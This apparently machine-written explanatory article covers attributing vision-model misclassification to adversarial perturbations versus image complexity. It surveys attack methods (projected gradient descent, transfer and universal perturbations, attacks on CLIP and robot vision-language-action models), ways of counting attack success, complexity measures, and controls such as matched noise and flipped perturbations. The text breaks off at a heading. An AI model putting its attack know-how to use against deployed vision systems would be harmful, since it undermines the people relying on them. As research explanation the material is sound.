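# Adversarial Perturbation or Image Complexity: Attributing Misclassification in Vision Models

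## Attacks, natural errors and measures of image complexity

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and outputs one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack alters the picture, usually very slightly, to make the classifier output the wrong label. The alteration is one possible cause of the error, but the picture may also have been hard to label before the attack, and the model may have been unreliable on pictures of that kind. Computer vision researchers disagree about how much each of these factors matters, partly because they count errors and measure image content in different ways.

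In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) attacked a photograph that a convolutional network (a network that slides small learned filters across the picture) correctly labelled "umbrella". Their first attack spread small changes evenly over the photograph and left visible patterns in its smooth areas. The second concentrated the changes in the busy areas, where people find them much harder to spot. After either attack, the network labelled the photograph "slug" with over 99% certainty. When they used random masks to apply the attack to only part of the picture, cutting the total strength of each update to 43%, 14% and 4% of the full amount, it still reached "slug" with the same certainty, after 14, 17 and 86 steps respectively.

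Comparing the predictions before and after the perturbation shows that the error would not have occurred without it. There are at least three possible explanations for why such a small change was enough. The perturbation may contain a pattern that raises the network's score for "slug" on almost any picture. The content of the photograph may have helped, because a cluttered scene already contains many features that compete with the umbrella. Or the photograph may have had a small margin, which is the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. All three can be true at once, and telling them apart requires controls such as random noise of the same size. Göpfert and colleagues remark that the line between an adversarial example and an ordinary misclassified picture is not entirely clear.

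### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

An attacker looks for an adversarial perturbation δ, a small change to a picture x computed to make the classifier f err, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the picture's true label. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ that the attack may use, as measured by a norm. Most work uses either the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

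The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-infinity size of 1, the maximum possible, and an L2 size of about 1.7. Moving every value by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level scale, gives an L-infinity size of only 0.03 but an L2 size of about 12. A claim that a model resists small perturbations therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

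In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions. With an L2 budget converted to average squared change per pixel value, they found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution rises. Comparisons of simple and complex pictures therefore need to hold resolution fixed, or a difference in size may be mistaken for a difference in content.

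Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients (how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel value). In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and applies the result to another model without querying it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 1,000 photographs perturbed using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. One standard iterative attack made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of them. The same perturbed files made VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassify 36.5%, and ViT, a transformer (a network that processes the picture as a sequence of patches), 7.5%.

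Measured transfer rates also depend on how many surrogates the attacker may try. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested 60 classifiers that label face images as authentic or manipulated, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Averaged over surrogates, the two attacks succeeded 7.21% and 19.52% of the time. When they took the best surrogate and attack for each image, the rate rose to 64.48%, even though they had excluded surrogates that shared the target's architecture or whose training data included the target's full training set.

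An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label chosen in advance, as with the slug. Most attacks compute an image-specific perturbation, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) lists both kinds in its glossary.

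Projected gradient descent is the standard white-box attack. It starts at or near the original image and computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label. It then changes the pixel values by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the changed image is outside the budget, the attack projects it back to the nearest point inside, which under L-infinity means clipping each value. The attack repeats these steps several times. The iterative attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark works this way, with ten steps of 1.6/255 each. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step version.

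The gradient used to compute the perturbation depends on the image and the model's weights, which are the other two candidate causes of a misclassification. For attribution, this means the perturbation is not an independent factor that an experimenter applies equally to every image.

The same attacks apply to vision-language models, which process text together with images. CLIP, a widely used one, scores how well a caption fits a picture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) turned CLIP into a classifier by using the caption "a photo of a" followed by each of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs. Other vision-language models answer questions about a picture in writing. For these models, an error is an answer that does not match a reference answer under the benchmark's scoring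 rule, as in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026). What counts as an error therefore also depends on that rule and on the wording of the question.

### Natural errors, induced errors and the images that count

A natural error is a wrong prediction on an unmodified image. An induced error is a wrong prediction on a perturbed image whose unmodified version the model classified correctly. Labelling the umbrella "slug" was an induced error. It would not have been one if the network had already mislabelled the unmodified photograph as "parasol".

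Formal definitions of an adversarial example differ in how they treat natural errors. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give three. The first requires only that the prediction change, the second that the new prediction be wrong for the perturbed image, and the third that it be wrong for the original image. They point out that the three nearly coincide for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation, because the original prediction is usually right and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. When the original prediction is wrong, however, an attack that accidentally corrects it produces an adversarial example under the first definition, and the third counts the natural error as adversarial even with zero perturbation.

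The same issue affects the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. Some researchers count every wrong prediction and divide by all images. Others count only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 images without an attack. Under attack, it misclassifies 240 of those 800 but correctly classifies 20 of the 200 it originally got wrong. The success rate is 42% by the first method and 30% by the second.

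| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, initially correct images only | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| Success rate, all images | (240 + 180) / 1,000 | 42% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | (560 + 20) / 1,000 | 58% |
| Robust accuracy (right before and under attack) | 560 / 1,000 | 56% |

With no perturbation at all, the first rate would be 0% and the second 20%.

Mamede and colleagues use the first count because it separates failures caused by the attack from errors that the detector made anyway. Zimmerli and colleagues use it too. Wang and colleagues count every wrong prediction on the adversarial images, as does *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* for untargeted attacks. A measure's name doesn't show which count it uses. In *SAIPAS* (2025), "fooling rate" means the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors, but in Akhtar and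 colleagues' glossary it means the share of all adversarial images that the model gets wrong.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much difference this makes in real data for a model that its developers had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. Three attacks (the one-step method, the iterative one, and a version with momentum) score 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9% on the undefended VGG-16, and 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% on the hardened model. The rate on the hardened model hardly changes from attack to attack, so it looks like a floor, and natural errors probably make up a good part of it. The targeted results also suggest this. A targeted attack on the hardened model's output scores reaches its chosen label 0.1% of the time, and an ordinary mistake would almost never land on that label by luck. To correct for natural errors, one would need to subtract the model's error rate on the untouched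 pictures.

Zimmerli and colleagues measured a related bias. When the original images are unavailable, they estimate the success rate from the drop in overall accuracy. In the invented test above, that gives (80 − 58) / 80, or 27.5%, instead of 30%, because the 20 accidental corrections offset some of the errors the attack caused. Across 36 models and 19 attacks, the estimate was on average 3.09 percentage points below the true rate, which they also attribute to accidental corrections. Their attacks were visible changes, such as masks and corruptions, with no limit on perturbation size, so the figure may not apply to small perturbations.

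The choice of denominator can make an attack's success rate appear to depend on image complexity when it does not. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of simple images and 30% of busy ones before any attack, and the attack then breaks half of the correctly classified images in each group and leaves the natural errors wrong. Measured over all images, with natural errors counted as successes, the attack succeeds on 55% of simple images and 65% of busy ones. Measured over initially correct images, it succeeds on 50% of both.

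Restricting the count also has a drawback, because it keeps only the busy pictures that the model classified correctly. Stricter filters remove more. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), the ImageNet tests use only pictures that every examined model classifies correctly. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, call a picture "easy" when different classifiers agree on its label. Of about a million photographs they downloaded, only 434,337 were labelled correctly by all three models they used. We can learn little from such a set about the cluttered or ambiguous pictures that the filter removed.

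Robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that calculating it exactly is NP-hard (in practice, intractable) even for a network with a single layer. Researchers estimate it by running strong attacks instead, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that this gives only an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. For the same reason, a failed attack on a single picture does not show that the picture's margin is large.

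### Measures of image complexity

"Image complexity" is an umbrella term for how much detail, structure or clutter a picture has. At least seven different quantities go under it.

**Histogram entropy** is the oldest and simplest. Count how often each grey level occurs, turn the counts into proportions pᵢ, and compute

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. This is Shannon's measure of information applied to pixel values. It is zero when every pixel has the same value, and as *Shannon Entropy based Randomness Measurement and Test for Image Encryption* (2011) explains, it peaks at log₂ of the number of levels when all of them are equally common. For an ordinary 8-bit picture the ceiling is 8 bits.

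**Local entropy** applies the same formula to a small window around each pixel. Göpfert and colleagues used it to find busy areas to hide their perturbations in. *T-MLA* (2025) scores a whole picture by computing the entropy in a circular window with a radius of 10 pixels, dividing by 8 bits, and averaging over all positions. The whole-image and local versions can differ a lot. For example, a picture whose left half is black and right half is white has a histogram entropy of 1 bit, but its local entropy is zero everywhere except near the border between the halves.

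**Compressed file size** is based on the idea that a picture with regularities needs a shorter description. Larkin (2016), in *Reflections on Shannon Information*, mentions lossless file size as a working definition of image information but points out that it is flawed, because mirroring or rotating a picture changes the file size without adding content. The size also depends on the compressor and on whether the compression is lossless or lossy.

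**Edge-filter texture** measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. *OTI* (2026) uses the Sobel operator, a standard edge filter, and sums the absolute responses over the whole picture or, for its Object Texture Intensity measure, over the main object only. Because a sum grows with picture size, it is interchangeable with an average only when all pictures are the same size. "Edge density" is an even looser term. *What Makes a Visualization Image Complex?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of pixels that lie on edges, while *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) uses it for the summed response of a bank of oriented filters.

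**Grey-level co-occurrence features** describe pairs of neighbouring pixels. Let P(i, j) be the proportion of pairs in which one pixel has level i and its neighbour level j. Pestana and colleagues compute six features from this table, including contrast, Σ P(i, j)(i − j)², and homogeneity, Σ P(i, j) / (1 + (i − j)²). They repeat the calculation at four angles because the features can depend on direction. For example, vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between levels 0 and 1, have a contrast of 1 along the rows and 0 down the columns.

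**Frequency-band energy** comes from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. The energy of a band is the sum of the squared strengths of its waves, and a picture with fine detail has more energy in the high bands. Co-occurrence statistics include a different feature also called "energy", the square root of Σ P(i, j)². This feature is highest for a blank picture, which has no energy in the high bands.

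**Object count** is the number of separate objects in the scene. Unlike the other six measures, it cannot be computed from pixel values alone, because a person or a detection model has to identify the objects. It also differs from object area, since a single object, such as a small bird in an empty sky, can cover very little of the frame.

Semantic ambiguity, where more than one label fits a picture, is different from all seven of these quantities. A plain, sharp photograph of a dog on a sofa is ambiguous if the label list contains both "dog" and "sofa" and the benchmark accepts only one of them. A picture of a dense thicket is complex but unambiguous if everyone agrees on its single label. Formal work often rules ambiguity out by assumption. For example, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assign each picture one fixed true label, and say that other researchers use a probability distribution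 over labels instead.

Human difficulty is another separate measure, and people can provide several kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. They can rate how complex a picture looks, and these ratings correlate with some computed measures, such as the edge density in the aesthetics toolbox. They can also try to name the object. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric masks over photographs and asked six people to sort them into ten classes, with 25 pictures at each level of opacity. The masks added shapes unrelated to the object, yet average human accuracy stayed above 93% at every level, while several models often deteriorated sharply from the lightest mask on. The test was small and the ten classes were easy to tell apart, but it shows that clutter can be added without making objects much harder for people to recognise. Finally, people can say whether two pictures look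 identical, as Göpfert and colleagues asked their 35 participants to do. These answers measure how visible a perturbation is rather than how hard the object is to recognise.

### What entropy leaves out

Two images can have the same histogram entropy but very different co-occurrence contrast and compressed size. A 64 × 64 pixel patch with four grey levels, 0 to 3, each covering a quarter of the area, has a histogram entropy of −4 × ¼ × log₂(¼) = 2 bits, compared with 0 for a uniform patch. It is 2 bits whether the levels form four wide vertical bands or are scattered at random, because entropy depends only on their proportions. Co-occurrence contrast along the rows is about 0.05 for the bands (3 of the 63 neighbouring pairs in each row differ, by one level) and about 2.5 for the random arrangement. The bands compress to almost nothing. The random arrangement needs about 1,024 bytes, or two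 bits per pixel, and no lossless compressor can do much better on average.

Histogram entropy does not depend on how an image's pixels are arranged. Heinz, Werbin and colleagues (2009), in *Computing spatial information from Fourier coefficient distributions*, compared a photograph of a flower with two rearrangements of its pixels, one sorted by brightness and one shuffled at random. All three have the same histogram entropy, but a measure based on lossless compression gave the lowest value for the sorted version, a higher one for the flower and the highest for the shuffled version. Larkin makes the same point with a smooth ramp from dark to light, which has the same histogram entropy as uniform random noise although the noise is visibly far more complex.

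Shuffling is also a useful test of the other measures. The table shows what their definitions imply for a typical photograph, one with smooth regions and recognisable objects.

| Measure | Effect of shuffling the pixels |
|---|---|
| Histogram entropy | Unchanged |
| Average local entropy | Usually rises, since each window now samples the whole picture |
| Lossless file size | Usually rises |
| Edge-filter texture | Usually rises |
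| Co-occurrence contrast | Usually rises |
| Frequency-band energy | Total unchanged; much of it moves to the high bands |
| Object count | Falls to zero |

"Usually" is needed because a picture that was close to noise at the outset has little structure left to lose.

The last row is hard to fit on a single scale of complexity. Shuffling raises four of the measures but destroys the object that the classifier is supposed to identify. An ideally encrypted picture has the highest possible histogram entropy and shows nothing recognisable. A street full of people in thick fog has a high object count but may use only a narrow range of greys, which gives it low entropy. An empty evening sky that fades from dark to light can have close to the maximum entropy.

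A high-entropy image is therefore not necessarily a complex one. If a study finds that high-entropy images are easier or harder to attack, it shows that vulnerability is related to the spread of grey levels. Testing for a similar relationship with fine texture, clutter or the number of objects requires separate measurements.

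## How experiments separate the perturbation from the image

When a model misclassifies an attacked image, researchers look for the cause by changing one thing and checking whether the error goes away. Comparing the model's predictions before and after the attack shows whether the perturbation was necessary for the error. Researchers can also add the same perturbation to other images. If it doesn't cause errors on most of them, it was not enough by itself, and something about the original image must have contributed.

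### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's errors under attack into those that happen without a perturbation and those that need one. They work with two labels, Y = +1 and Y = −1, and a score f(X) whose sign is the model's prediction for the image X. They then define three probabilities:

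- Natural error, R_nat, is the probability that the model gives X itself the wrong label.
- Robust error, R_rob, is the probability that the model gives the wrong label to at least one input within the budget ε of X.
- Boundary error, R_bdy, is the probability that the model labels X correctly but X lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the prediction switches.

These satisfy

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

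The unmodified image is one of the inputs within ε, so every natural error is also a robust error. Every other robust error involves an image that the model labels correctly but that some allowed change pushes across the decision boundary. No image belongs to both groups, so the probability of a robust error is the sum of their probabilities.

In the previous section's invented test of 1,000 images, the 240 induced errors amount to 24 points of boundary error. Adding the 20 points of natural error gives the measured robust error of 44%.

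The formula separates the errors that occur only with a perturbation from those that occur without one, but it doesn't explain why a small perturbation was enough. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which X is a number between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that gets every label right has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1, because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0.

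All of the perfect classifier's errors under attack are boundary errors, but many of them occur because the stripes in the data are narrow. If the stripes were ten times as wide, the same perturbation budget would reach the boundary from only about a fifth of the points. The example is extreme in that the perturbation also changes the true label, which a small change to a photograph normally doesn't do.

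### Controls for size, pattern and content

The **clean image** is the control for natural errors. It has to go through the same processing as the attacked image, or the processing may cause the error. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) squeezed the pixel values of all their photographs, clean and attacked, into the range 40 to 215 so that a perturbation could not push any value outside the valid range. Because both sets went through this step, the loss of contrast could not explain any difference between them.

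A clean-image control does not rule out that any change of the same size would have caused the error. The most common way to test this is with random noise of equal norm. This noise is a matched control, meaning a non-adversarial change with the same size or statistics as the adversarial perturbation. If the model also fails on the noisy image, the image was fragile and the attacker did not need to calculate a perturbation to cause the error.

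Whether random noise matches an attack in size depends on the norm. Suppose an attack moves every pixel value up or down by exactly 8/255. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and +8/255 has the same L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm is about 58% as large. Moving each value by 8/255 in a random direction matches both. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) matched the L2 norm by drawing random vectors as long as the attack was allowed to be. These changed 10% of predictions, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation.

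Matching a perturbation's actual size is also safer than matching the budget it was allowed. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) describes such a control for the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. The researchers first attacked small photographs with a cap on the change to any single pixel value. For each success, they attacked the same photograph again without the cap, using the L1 size of the first perturbation as the budget. The new attack succeeded on 99.29% of these photographs. Its largest change to a pixel value had a median of 0.306, almost five times the 0.063 of the capped attack, so matching the L1 size did not match the L-infinity size, which is the largest change.

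"Matched" sometimes refers to the effect of a change instead of its size. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, adjusted one attack and six ordinary changes, such as blur and occlusion, until each lowered accuracy by about 10 points. This suited their purpose of comparing training methods, but it can't show whether the attack does more damage than blur, because they set the damage to be equal.

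For an attack that places a visible patch in the scene, the equivalent control is a patch of the same size with different contents. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampered AI models, compares optimised patches with plain black ones, random noise and an unfamiliar road sign. In the background of the scene, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. In the foreground, the black patch sometimes worked, though never as well as the optimised one. Part of a foreground patch's effect may therefore come from its presence rather than its pattern, and comparing the patched image only with the clean one would not separate the two.

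Adversarial perturbations often contain edges and textures that noise lacks, and these might cause errors wherever they fall on the image. A **flipped perturbation** tests this because flipping preserves the norm and the texture but breaks the alignment with the photograph. Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations against ten networks, turned them upside down and added them to the same photographs. On two networks left out of the attack, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the type of image. The flipped ones changed at most about 1.5% of predictions.

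Elsayed and colleagues ran the same comparison on 38 people, who saw each photograph for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were large enough to notice, changing each pixel by up to 32 of the 256 brightness levels. People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones, so a general loss of image quality does not explain the extra errors.

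Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and point out another possible explanation, that the original perturbation might cover the parts of the photograph that distinguish a cat from a dog while the flipped version misses them. When 50 people had unlimited time, their error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones, which suggests that covering those parts may account for some of the effect.

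They therefore ran a stricter test with much smaller perturbations. They perturbed the same photograph towards two different wrong labels, showed people both versions, and asked which looked more like one of those labels. People's choice between the same two versions changed with the label they were asked about, which hiding the true object can't explain. When the perturbation could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels, the smallest limit tested, people chose the version perturbed towards that label on 52% of trials, against 50% by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

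A **shuffled perturbation** is a weaker control than a flipped one. Shuffling its pixels keeps every norm and the full set of values but destroys the texture, which leaves something close to random noise. (The "shuffling analyses" that Veerabadran and colleagues mention are a statistical check against chance and a different procedure.)

Flipping a perturbation breaks its alignment with the image and also turns the pattern upside down. An upside-down pattern might have no effect on a network trained on upright photographs, whatever the image. A **transplanted perturbation**, which is moved to another image without being flipped, avoids this problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the perturbation for one randomly chosen photograph, rescaled it to various L2 norms and added it to the ImageNet validation photographs. It changed far fewer of the network's predictions than a universal perturbation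 of comparable norm. Perturbations computed for a single image thus seem to depend heavily on that image, although universal perturbations show that an attack can work without this dependence.

A more complete experiment would add every perturbation in a set to every image, including the one it was made for. Each perturbation's average success across the images would measure its general strength, and the average success of all the perturbations on an image would measure that image's general fragility. If perturbations succeed more often on the images they were made for than these averages predict, the difference would measure how much the match between perturbation and image matters.

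The remaining control is to **vary the content at a fixed perturbation budget**. Elsayed and colleagues used the same attack and budget on three groups of photographs: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. On one of the networks not used to create the perturbations, the success rates were 87%, 85% and 57%. The difference must therefore come from the photographs, their labels or how the network handles them.

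The size of this difference also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The network's accuracy on the attacked photographs was 8.7%, 9.4% and 13%, so it misclassified the vegetables almost as often as the animals. It apparently gave many of the vegetables a wrong label other than the attackers' target.

### Two controls in a robot experiment

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, used similar controls on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They altered the surface texture of an object in a simulated scene and measured how often the robot failed its task. On a set of tasks about spatial relations, one of the models, OpenVLA, failed 15.6% of the time with the unaltered object and 95.8% with the adversarial texture. The failure rate was 96.7% when the attack was designed to cause a particular wrong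 movement.

To test whether any unfamiliar texture would cause failures, the researchers recoloured the object green, red, yellow or blue, or added random noise to its surface. The failure rates were between 18.8% and 24.6%. They also tested whether the software contributed, because the attack drew the object with a different graphics program from the rest of the scene. With the normal texture, using the second program raised the failure rate from 15.6% to 16.8%, the largest increase on any of the four sets of tasks.

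Of the 95.8% failure rate, 15.6 points were there before the attack, random noise accounts for another 9, and the adversarial texture adds about 71. The last figure is probably less exact than it looks, because Chen and colleagues give no size for the noise alongside these results, and some of the 71 points could come from the adversarial texture being a larger change than the noise. These rates are also not comparable with misclassification rates, because a task takes hundreds of camera frames and one failure can follow from many small errors in movement.

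On the longest tasks, OpenVLA failed 45.4% of the time without any change, 52.2% with noise and 90.9% with the adversarial texture. The failure rate under attack is close to the 95.8% for the spatial tasks, but it is only about 39 points higher than the rate with noise, because the model already failed more than half the time with noise alone.

### A worked example

The same problem can reverse a comparison between simple and complex images. Suppose a researcher defines complexity by one stated measure and tests 500 images of each kind. The model fails on 25 simple and 150 complex images before any modification, on 30 and 170 with random noise of the same norm as the attack, and on 350 and 375 under the attack. Assume that every image that fails unmodified also fails with noise, and that every image that fails with noise also fails under attack.

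| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Fail unmodified | 25 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Fail with matched noise | 30 of 500 | 170 of 500 |
| Fail under attack | 350 of 500 | 375 of 500 |
| Raw failure rate under attack | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Induced by the attack | 325/475 = 68.4% | 225/350 = 64.3% |
| Induced by noise | 5/475 = 1.1% | 20/350 = 5.7% |
| Added by the attack beyond noise | 320/475 = 67.4% | 205/350 = 58.6% |

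Complex images look easier to attack when the researcher compares raw misclassification rates, but excluding natural errors makes simple images look easier to attack by 4.1 points. Subtracting the failures caused by noise widens this gap to 8.8 points, because complex images are more sensitive to changes of any kind.

The causes of failure also differ between the two groups. Of the 375 complex images that fail under attack, 150 (40%) would have failed without any perturbation, 20 needed only noise, and 205 (55%) needed the adversarial pattern. Of the 350 simple images that fail under attack, 320 (91%) needed the adversarial pattern. Complex images therefore fail more often under attack and are more sensitive to noise, but the adversarial pattern itself causes fewer of their failures.

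With groups of this size, the reversal could be due to chance. The 4.1-point gap in induced errors is only about 1.2 times its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies at random. The researcher would need several times as many images to be confident that simple ones are easier to attack.

### Budgets, timing and confounded properties

The example uses a single budget, and a different one could change the result. If the budget is large enough, the attack succeeds on almost every image, and this ceiling effect hides real differences between images. Elsayed and colleagues' data show a ceiling effect on the ten networks they used to compute the perturbations. The success rate on those networks was 100% for every type of photograph because they had kept only the perturbations that fooled all ten. The differences between animals and vegetables appeared only on the other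 two networks.

Margins avoid this problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that researchers who run an attack without a budget report how large a change each image needed, because such an attack should always succeed. The smallest perturbation that an attack finds is an upper limit on the image's margin. From these figures, researchers can calculate the share of images that stay correctly classified at each budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the result the robustness–perturbation curve and argues that it should be the main tool for evaluating robustness.

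The curves for two groups of images can cross. Suppose half of the complex images have a margin of 1 and half have a margin of 5, while every simple image has a margin of 3. With a budget of 2, the attack breaks half of the complex images and none of the simple ones. With a budget of 4, it still breaks half of the complex images but also all of the simple ones. Two researchers who each tested a different one of these budgets would reach opposite conclusions about which group is more vulnerable, even though both measured correctly. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences gave results for only one budget.

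Researchers also have to measure complexity before the attack, because the perturbation changes it. If an attack raises half the pixels in a flat grey patch by 8 levels and lowers the other half by 8, the histogram entropy goes from 0 bits to 1. An image already at the maximum of 8 bits can't go higher. Measuring complexity after the attack would make simple and complex images look more alike than they were.

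The distortion also varies with the attack. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations disrupted some edges, strengthened others and altered textures, though they did not test this formally. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a transformer contained more edges than those computed on a convolutional network. Measuring edge-filter texture after the attack could therefore give the same photograph different complexity scores depending on the target model.

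A correctly measured difference between complex and simple images may still be due to another property, such as object size. Suppose objects are small in 80% of complex images and 20% of simple ones, and an attack succeeds on 80% of images with small objects and 50% of images with large ones, regardless of complexity. The attack then succeeds on 74% of complex images and 56% of simple ones, and object size accounts for the whole 18-point gap. To attribute a difference to one property, a researcher has to keep the other measured properties fixed, for example by comparing only images whose objects are the same size, though unmeasured properties may still differ.

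Elsayed and colleagues dealt with one such property by hand, removing photographs with large green lawns from their cat and dog images. Almost all of these photographs showed dogs, so people could have answered "dog" from the colour alone. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports five experiments on the apparent agreement between people and networks about what adversarial images show. The agreement depended on the choice of images, the answers participants could choose from, the attack algorithm and the network's training data, and it fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for these factors.

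Editing images is another way to vary one property, but most edits change several. Blurring the background lowers edge-filter texture, and it usually lowers compressed file size and high-frequency energy too. If the blurred images are harder to attack, the experiment shows that blurring helped, but not which of the three properties was responsible.

### Why the causes have no fixed percentages

Even with every control in place, there is generally no single correct answer to how much of the error came from the perturbation and how much from the image. In the worked example, the failure rates are:

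| | Unmodified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5% | 70% |
| Complex | 30% | 75% |

Going from a simple, unmodified image to a complex, attacked one raises the failure rate by 70 points. If the attack is added first, it raises the rate by 65 points and complexity adds the other 5, so the attack accounts for 93% of the increase. If complexity is added first, it raises the rate by 25 points and the attack adds 45, so the attack accounts for 64%. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the effect of the attack depends on the type of image, which statisticians call an interaction.

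Averaging the two orders gives the attack 55 points and complexity 15. These averages are the Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among its contributors. This is a reasonable convention for sharing the credit, but it is still a choice, and adding the model as a third factor would generally change the shares.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The attack raises the error rate by 65 percentage points for simple images and 45 for complex ones. As a share of the images the model initially classified correctly, the attack causes errors on 68.4% of simple images and 64.3% of complex ones, which is nearly the same. Someone using the second scale could say that complexity hardly affects the attack.

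The problem is clearest for a single image. Suppose it has a margin of 3 and the perturbation moves it a distance of 4 straight towards the boundary, causing the model to misclassify it. The model would have been correct without the perturbation or with a margin of 5. The failure required both the perturbation and the small margin, so neither accounts for a separate percentage of it.

Interactions also occur in measured data. In two of the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, the effect on people's choices grew faster for some target labels than for others as the perturbation budget rose from 2 to 16 brightness levels, so a single number could not describe the effect of a larger perturbation for all labels.

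## The view that the perturbation causes the error

An induced error needs both an image and a perturbation, but one may be far more unusual than the other. Researchers who attribute the error to the perturbation argue that the images are ordinary, because classifiers label them correctly even under heavy random noise and fail only when someone computes a change to cause an error. If this is right, almost any image could be misclassified this way, and an explanation of the error must show how the adversarial change differs from the many harmless changes of the same size.

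### Small attacks and large noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how much larger random noise has to be than an adversarial attack to do similar damage. They used small images from CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and a German collection of traffic signs. For each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, they trained a convolutional network to tell the two apart. For each image that a network labelled correctly, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 equally spaced distances along it, up to an L2 norm of 5. They took the shortest distance that changed the network's label as the attack size for that image.

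They then tested each image the attack had succeeded on with 2,000 random perturbations, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the image's attack size. An image counted as sensitive to noise if even one of the 2,000 changed its label. They also tested two ready-made networks on 20,480 ImageNet photographs. The table gives results for test images. The first percentage column gives shares of the correctly labelled images, and the noise columns give shares of the images the attack succeeded on.

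| Images | Attack | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

(For the three sets of small images, each figure is a median over several pairs of classes.)

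The counting rule favours noise because it compares one attack with 2,000 draws of noise per image. Even so, noise of twice the attack's size almost never worked. The 40.6% for CIFAR-10 at ten times the size includes every image for which even one of the 2,000 draws succeeded. The comparison is also conservative because the attack followed a single gradient without updating it. A better attack would probably have caused errors on more images with smaller changes.

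On CIFAR-10 test images, the smallest successful attack had a mean L2 norm of 0.35 for cats against dogs and 1.47 for cars against horses. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in each image, that would be a change of about 1.6 or 6.8 brightness levels out of 256. Within each task, the standard deviation was more than half the mean, so some images needed several times as much change as others. Sutton and colleagues' data therefore show that the adversarial direction matters a great deal, but also that how far an attacker must go along it depends on the classes and the image.

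### Why noise misses the boundary

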